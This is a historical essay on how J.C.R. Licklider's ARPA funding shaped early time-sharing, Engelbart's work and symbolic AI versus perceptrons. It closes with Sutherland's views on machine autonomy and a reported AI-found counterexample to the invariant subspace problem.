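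Newell could not name anything in particular that the first money had bought at Carnegie Tech. It paid salaries and supported students who were already at work. "We didn't decide to do anything with it," he said, and he called the place "decidedly un-entrepreneurial." Later in the 1960s, Carnegie Tech and ARPA avoided arguing over who owned what by splitting the whole cost of the computation center, with ARPA paying 55 percent and the school 45. ARPA also supported every member of the computer science faculty, including those who did not work on AI, so students could choose whom to work with without asking who had a grant.

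This arrangement helps explain why Newell, who said he had never worried about money, wrote in 1984 that ARPA's effort "had not been in our wildest imaginings." The earlier money had supported a few people and their programs, while ARPA's supported a whole community of researchers. Newell said that Carnegie Tech itself contributed almost nothing when it created a computer science department in 1965. Licklider's money helped create a department that could train people to carry on work like the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, though it did not produce the ideas behind those programs.

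### SDC and Berkeley: new time-sharing systems

SDC was the only one of the four sites where Licklider wanted to change what people were doing. He told Aspray and Norberg that its staff were studying how to improve existing methods when he wanted new ones, and that he hated to see its SAGE computer, the Q-32, running batch jobs. But he admired some of the work, including what he considered the first thoughtful approach to large databases. In another SDC project, a computer projected text onto a translucent desk. A user could write proofreader's marks on the desk with a light pen, and the computer would recognize them and correct the text. The room had to be so dark that nobody could read the book being corrected, but Licklider still thought this better than any editing he had seen with a mouse.

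Fredkin's contract brought ideas from Cambridge to Santa Monica, and Corbató and McCarthy were on an ARPA advisory group for SDC's time-sharing system. At SDC, Licklider picked out Jules Schwartz, who had created the programming language JOVIAL, and supported him "to the hilt." Schwartz turned the Q-32 into a time-shared computer quickly enough for Project MAC's visitors to use it in the summer of 1963. Licklider admitted that SDC's people disliked being told what to do, and that he was "cheating a little bit," because they had every right to their own vision.

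SDC's AI budget was for heuristic programming and the theory of computation. Newell explained that "heuristic programming" first meant applying AI methods to management problems but had become another name for AI. This work seems to have mattered less to Licklider than converting the Q-32. When he listed what he had liked at SDC, he named databases, complex programs and displays, but not AI.

Licklider's money also built a second new system, on a smaller machine, at Berkeley. Edward Feigenbaum, who was a young assistant professor there at the time, said in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989) that Licklider came to ask him for an AI project and his colleague Harry Huskey for a time-sharing project. Huskey left for a year in India soon after the money arrived, and David Evans, who had just joined the faculty, took his place. Evans and Feigenbaum chose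 a computer made by Scientific Data Systems. Licklider wanted Berkeley to compete with MIT by working on medium-sized machines. He recalled that the system was running before he left ARPA, and it later became a commercial product, the SDS 940. Feigenbaum moved to Stanford at the start of 1965 and took his ARPA funding with him.

### What Licklider claimed for himself

Aspray and Norberg asked Licklider more than once what he had accomplished, and he was reluctant to name any technical result. "There's nothing I can point to with pride and say, 'I did that,'" he said. He said two years was too short to do anything significant from the beginning, so he had to "buy into things and finish them and make them demonstrable." People would then have something to look at "without realizing that I didn't do them." ONR had already got Corbató started, and IPTO could not have begun such a project and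 had it running in time. Berkeley already had a laboratory and a computer. SDC had a hundred or two hundred programmers at work before he arrived.

Licklider's answer fits MIT and Carnegie Tech well, but it is too modest about SDC, which changed course only because he pressed it to. He was habitually modest, and according to the catalog note for the Computer History Museum's *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) interview*, he "consistently deflects any special place in history."

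Licklider claimed to have been good at choosing people and to have brought them together into a community that both competed and cooperated. He thought choosing Sutherland as his successor was perhaps the best thing he did. Most of his colleagues preferred spending the government's money in a laboratory to handing it out in Washington. Sutherland was such a junior officer that ARPA's managers had to make sure no colonel would report to him.

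Licklider had little chance to show the results to the military, because he got a console in his Pentagon office, connected to computers in Cambridge and California, only two or three days before he left. A steady stream of generals and admirals then came to Sutherland to try it. He moved the console into a room just big enough for one person, because an admiral would not touch the keys while junior officers were watching.

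## Which ideas about AI and computing gained from his choices, and which lost?

Time-sharing gained most directly from Licklider's choices. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) whose aims were close to Licklider's, was among those who lost out. Engelbart wanted computers to make people better at handling complicated and urgent problems, which he called augmenting human intellect. He first pictured this in 1951, imagining himself working with text and graphics at a large screen while colleagues worked with him from other consoles on the same computer.

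### Engelbart's first year

In the memoir that accompanies *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Engelbart says that by 1959 he had a small grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. He says in the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987) that the grant covered about half of what he needed and left nothing for building equipment. SRI made up the difference. The same Air Force office was paying someone to simulate how gnats cluster. A friend warned Engelbart that he sounded like "all the other charlatans."

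AI researchers did not help him. When he approached Newell's group, they saw little reason to build special tools for people if machines were going to be smart enough anyway. In 1961 a government agency turned him down, saying the Palo Alto area was too far from the centers of computer expertise for him to find staff.

The Air Force grant produced a 134-page report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, which the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* dates to October 1962, the month Licklider started at ARPA. Engelbart took the report to Licklider with a proposal, thinking he could hardly refuse because he had been advertising man-computer symbiosis. By early 1963 Engelbart had a contract, which he remembered as "a couple of hundred thousand dollars."

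Engelbart had proposed building an interactive workstation around a local computer. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to SDC's Q-32 in Santa Monica, more than 300 miles away, and to experiment under a time-sharing system that SDC had not yet finished. The size of the contract may help explain this, since Licklider thought a laboratory with its own computer needed at least $300,000 and Engelbart's contract was for less.

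The arrangement worked badly. Engelbart's one programmer wrote code in Menlo Park, then traveled south to test it on a small display and keyboard far from the computer. The Q-32 ran in time-sharing mode for only a couple of hours a day and kept crashing. Engelbart wanted his group to "bootstrap" by building a text-editing tool, using it for its own reports and programs, and improving it from experience. That required regular access to a computer, which the group didn't have. Later in 1963 the group set up a data link to Santa Monica, managed by a small Control Data computer in Menlo Park that cost over $100,000 and stored its files on paper tape. In the memoir that Irby introduces, Engelbart calls the first year "very unproductive relative to the purposes and plan of our project."

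Licklider's decision was only one cause. Engelbart's managers at SRI thought his ideas were too far out, and when the ARPA money came they put John Wensley in charge of the project. Engelbart told the Stanford Oral History Project that he could talk to the staff only when his manager was in the room. Wensley designed an editor in which the user had to type "DELETE WORD" in full. Engelbart wanted the user to type just the two initials, since an interactive computer could show at once whether it had interpreted the command correctly, but he could not persuade Wensley. He might have lost much of that year even with a computer of his own.

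Licklider then agreed to support something closer to the original plan, but could not offer enough to pay for both a small staff and a computer. Months earlier, Engelbart had visited Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA headquarters who later ran IPTO, and left him a copy of the report. Taylor gave NASA's Langley Research Center money for its own computing work on condition that an additional $80,000 went to Engelbart. Together with Licklider's money, this was enough for the group to start again with a stand-alone machine.

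ARPA's support for Engelbart's work grew under Licklider's successors. NASA contributed until 1969, and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center became a major sponsor. ARPA and Rome continued their funding until 1977, although from 1974 they paid mostly for applications that other organizations had specified. These sponsors funded the mouse and the oN-Line System, or NLS, which Engelbart demonstrated at a computer conference in San Francisco in December 1968.

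Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had found Engelbart working "on a shoestring" and had "funded him pretty well." He gave Engelbart far more than the Air Force had, but attached a condition that wasted some of the money. Engelbart eventually adopted time-sharing, once he could get a system that worked. By 1968 several people could use NLS at once on an SDS 940, the commercial computer that came out of Licklider's time-sharing project at Berkeley.

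### Time-sharing before graphics

Licklider's treatment of Engelbart was part of a wider preference for time-sharing. He greatly admired Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen that Ivan Sutherland wrote on the single-user TX-2. But eight of Licklider's first nine contractors had some connection with time-sharing, and he admitted to Aspray and Norberg that there "was not really very much graphics." His writings support his reputation as a founder of graphical, interactive computing better than his funding does.

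Licklider gave two reasons for this order of priorities. The practical one was that he needed time-sharing systems before anyone could do research on man-computer interaction. Engelbart's proposal is evidence against this, because one person with a display and a modest computer could have studied interaction in 1963. Time-sharing was necessary only to offer the results to many people at a price they could afford.

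Licklider's other reason was economic. In his 1964 paper on AI and command and control, he argued that a complex information system takes an enormous amount of programming, and that a large, fast computer would make each programmer's work easier. One programmer's work could not justify the cost, but "sensibly simultaneous time sharing" would spread the cost over many programmers. This is a better argument for a programming laboratory than for a command post, where an officer needs to see a changing situation on a screen.

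It took about two years for graphics to become a firm part of the program. Sutherland made it one when he took over IPTO in 1964, and he funded Larry Roberts of Lincoln Laboratory to work on displays for time-shared computers. Graphics and time-sharing were still hard to combine. In 1965 Roberts warned that the common practice of sacrificing a display's performance to reduce its cost was dangerous.

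Whether time-sharing needed Licklider's help is open to question, because most computer manufacturers had announced systems of their own by 1965. Engelbart, who had more reason than most to resent time-sharing, told the Stanford Oral History Project that it would have taken much longer to spread if ARPA "hadn't just made it happen." In his view, IBM did not believe in it and started only after others had proved that it worked.

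### What loose money did for symbolic AI

Symbolic AI gained from both the amount of Licklider's funding and its terms. The National Research Council credits IPTO with turning AI from small projects into a large, prominent field. Licklider and his immediate successors defined AI broadly to include problem solving, theorem proving, language, pattern recognition and even graphics. As a result, Minsky, McCarthy and Newell could work essentially without regard to immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years. The AI group at Project MAC had few specific objectives for its share of the budget.

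These terms gave the three men's groups unusual control over which problems were worth studying. An applicant for an ordinary grant must describe a problem in advance and convince reviewers, some of whom may doubt the whole approach. Under IPTO, the head of the laboratory made that judgment. If work on theorem proving suggested an idea about language, a student could follow it without anyone writing a new proposal. The National Research Council says that work in one area spilled easily into others, which made AI ideal for graduate education, and that enrollment at each center grew rapidly in the first decade of ARPA's support.

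The growth in money and students is well documented, but it is harder to show that the money determined what the field would study. Newell, in a 1983 history, described the early 1960s as a time when everyone with a mechanical theory of the mind went to the same conferences. They disagreed about whether to work with symbols or continuous signals, study problem solving or recognition, draw on psychology or the physiology of the brain, and build machines that performed well from the start or machines that learned. Newell thought these disputes had merged into one by about 1965, with symbolic AI on one side.

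IPTO's first university contracts date from 1963, so they had little time to cause a division that was essentially complete by 1965. The symbolic researchers also had working programs from the 1950s. Licklider's money probably did more to prolong their lead than to create it, because it gave them large computers and a steady supply of students trained in their methods.

AI also did better than Licklider's own opinions would suggest. He expected partnership between people and computers to produce results sooner than AI, but the AI group at MIT received about $770,000 a year, nearly four times what Engelbart remembered his contract being worth. The time-sharing systems were meant to serve partnership too, so the difference in funding doesn't show that Licklider neglected it. But the AI researchers got money to pursue their own program, while Engelbart at first had to fit his into someone else's.

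### Who paid for the perceptron

The main rival to symbolic AI was the neural network, and its best-known example was the perceptron of Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell. A perceptron consists of simple units loosely modeled on nerve cells. In the most basic form, each input has a weight, and the output unit fires if the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. A trainer shows the machine examples of different shapes instead of writing rules for telling them apart. Each time the machine gives a wrong answer, a fixed procedure adjusts the weights slightly to favor the right answer.

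ONR paid for this work. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed two former ONR officials, Marshall Yovits and Marvin Denicoff, and concluded that ONR was Rosenblatt's main source of money and probably his only one. Denicoff said that ONR had $40,000 or $50,000 for such work, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. On those figures, the AI group at MIT had at least 15 times as much as Rosenblatt. However, Richard O'Brien, a Cornell colleague, said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in grants until a few years before. O'Brien may have been counting grants for Rosenblatt's other research, which ranged from memory in rats to a method for detecting planets around other stars.

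There is no good evidence that Licklider refused to fund perceptrons. Olazaran places Rosenblatt's failure to win ARPA's support in the mid- and late 1960s, after Licklider had left, and could not establish exactly when Rosenblatt's existing funding was cut. Cornell was not among the organizations that IPTO was funding in the spring of 1963. But Licklider mostly found researchers through people he already knew, so he could have passed over Rosenblatt without considering him.

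Licklider was not hostile to models of the brain. His 1952 talk on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of learning inspired a group at IBM to program a neural network, and at ARPA he used his behavioral science budget to fund what he called "neuronal work." The only hint that he gave such models a lower priority is his 1961 draft report for the Air Force, which recommended money for AI and symbiosis and also covered bionics, the imitation of living systems in machines. Of these three fields, perceptrons had most in common with bionics. This is weak evidence, however, and he may never have had to decide whether to fund perceptrons.

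### Did ARPA starve neural networks?

Neural networks underlie today's leading AI systems, so it is tempting to blame ARPA for the long delay. But the approach was already in trouble for technical reasons. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some very simple distinctions. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should fire only when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

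- With both inputs at 0 the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only one input at 1 the unit must fire, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- With both inputs at 1 the unit must stay off, so *a* + *b* is no greater than *t*.

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any. Adding another layer of units solves the problem, but researchers in the 1960s had no good way to train a network with several adjustable layers.

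Olazaran describes how other groups gave up on neural networks. Bernard Widrow at Stanford had trouble with his neural network machines and moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems, where the same mathematics worked well. At SRI, Charles Rosen's group had built a neural network machine called Minos. When its funding ran out in 1966, most of the group thought it impractical to continue, and they turned to robots controlled by symbolic AI. According to the National Research Council, ARPA also invested in Rosen's new AI center at SRI. The SRI group's move is a documented case of researchers changing their approach when their funding changed, but it happened two years after Licklider left.

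In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book with proofs of what single-layer machines could not do in practice. They wrote it partly because they believed that "funding and research energy were being dissipated" on attempts to put such networks to practical use. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the machines to several layers would be sterile. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that the potential of multilayer networks was still mostly unexplored.

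Olazaran argues that neither opinion was necessarily better at the time. Readers took the book as a verdict on every kind of neural network, although its proofs applied to only one kind, and he attributes this partly to the strength symbolic AI had gained with ARPA's backing. In a 1996 article, he again traced the official version of the debate to symbolic AI's success in establishing itself as an institution. That success explains why the verdict was so broad and lasted so long, but not why Widrow and Rosen had stopped several years before the book came out.

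The two ONR officials doubted that more money would have helped. Yovits thought a large perceptron would have been "pointless" with the electronics of the time, and Denicoff believed that any research program makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress within a few years. Both men had made funding decisions in this area, so they had some motive to think that ONR had given enough. Yovits's point is also mainly about equipment, but the field lacked a method for training networks with several layers. Finding one required mathematicians and students with time to work on it, and IPTO was paying for such people in symbolic AI. More money might have produced a method before the 1980s, when researchers used one to revive neural networks, but nobody can know.

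Denicoff also said that Rosenblatt failed to attract ARPA because he did not offer a large practical benefit. Licklider had not demanded one from Minsky, McCarthy or Newell. Timing may partly explain the difference. Federal research funding grew more slowly from about 1965, and officials began to ask for more direct results. By then the symbolic groups already had laboratories, but Rosenblatt still needed funding for his.

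ARPA probably did not cause the decline of neural networks in the mid-1960s, but its preference for symbolic AI made it harder for neural network research to recover. Licklider contributed to this by funding symbolic AI early, when he could still do so without asking for practical results.

### Partnership or autonomy

Sutherland shared Licklider's enthusiasm for interactive computing but disagreed with him about its future. As director of IPTO, he discussed a proposed "semi-automated" laboratory in which a mathematician would use a computer to prove theorems he could not prove alone. Sutherland asked what would happen if AI researchers built a machine that could prove new theorems by itself. "What then becomes of our semi-automated mathematical laboratory?" he said. "It's useless." He predicted that in the distant future people would lose interest in partnerships at a console and computers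 would sense and act on the world directly. He funded McCarthy's development of robots, which was a step in that direction.

Licklider had already conceded in 1960 that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, so he and Sutherland disagreed mainly about how much the period before then mattered. Licklider wanted to build for that period, while Sutherland saw it more as a stage on the way to machines that would not need a human partner.

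A result from December 2026 comes close to Sutherland's example. Linear operators are rules for transforming the points of a space. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reported that an internal model at the AI company Anthropic had found a counterexample, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

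Sutherland was right that a machine could find a new proof by itself. In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would have formed the hypothesis and the computer would have done the routine work. But "useless" was too strong for the human part. Mathematicians had posed the problem decades earlier, and Anthropic's researchers still went through the argument, although software could check its logic.
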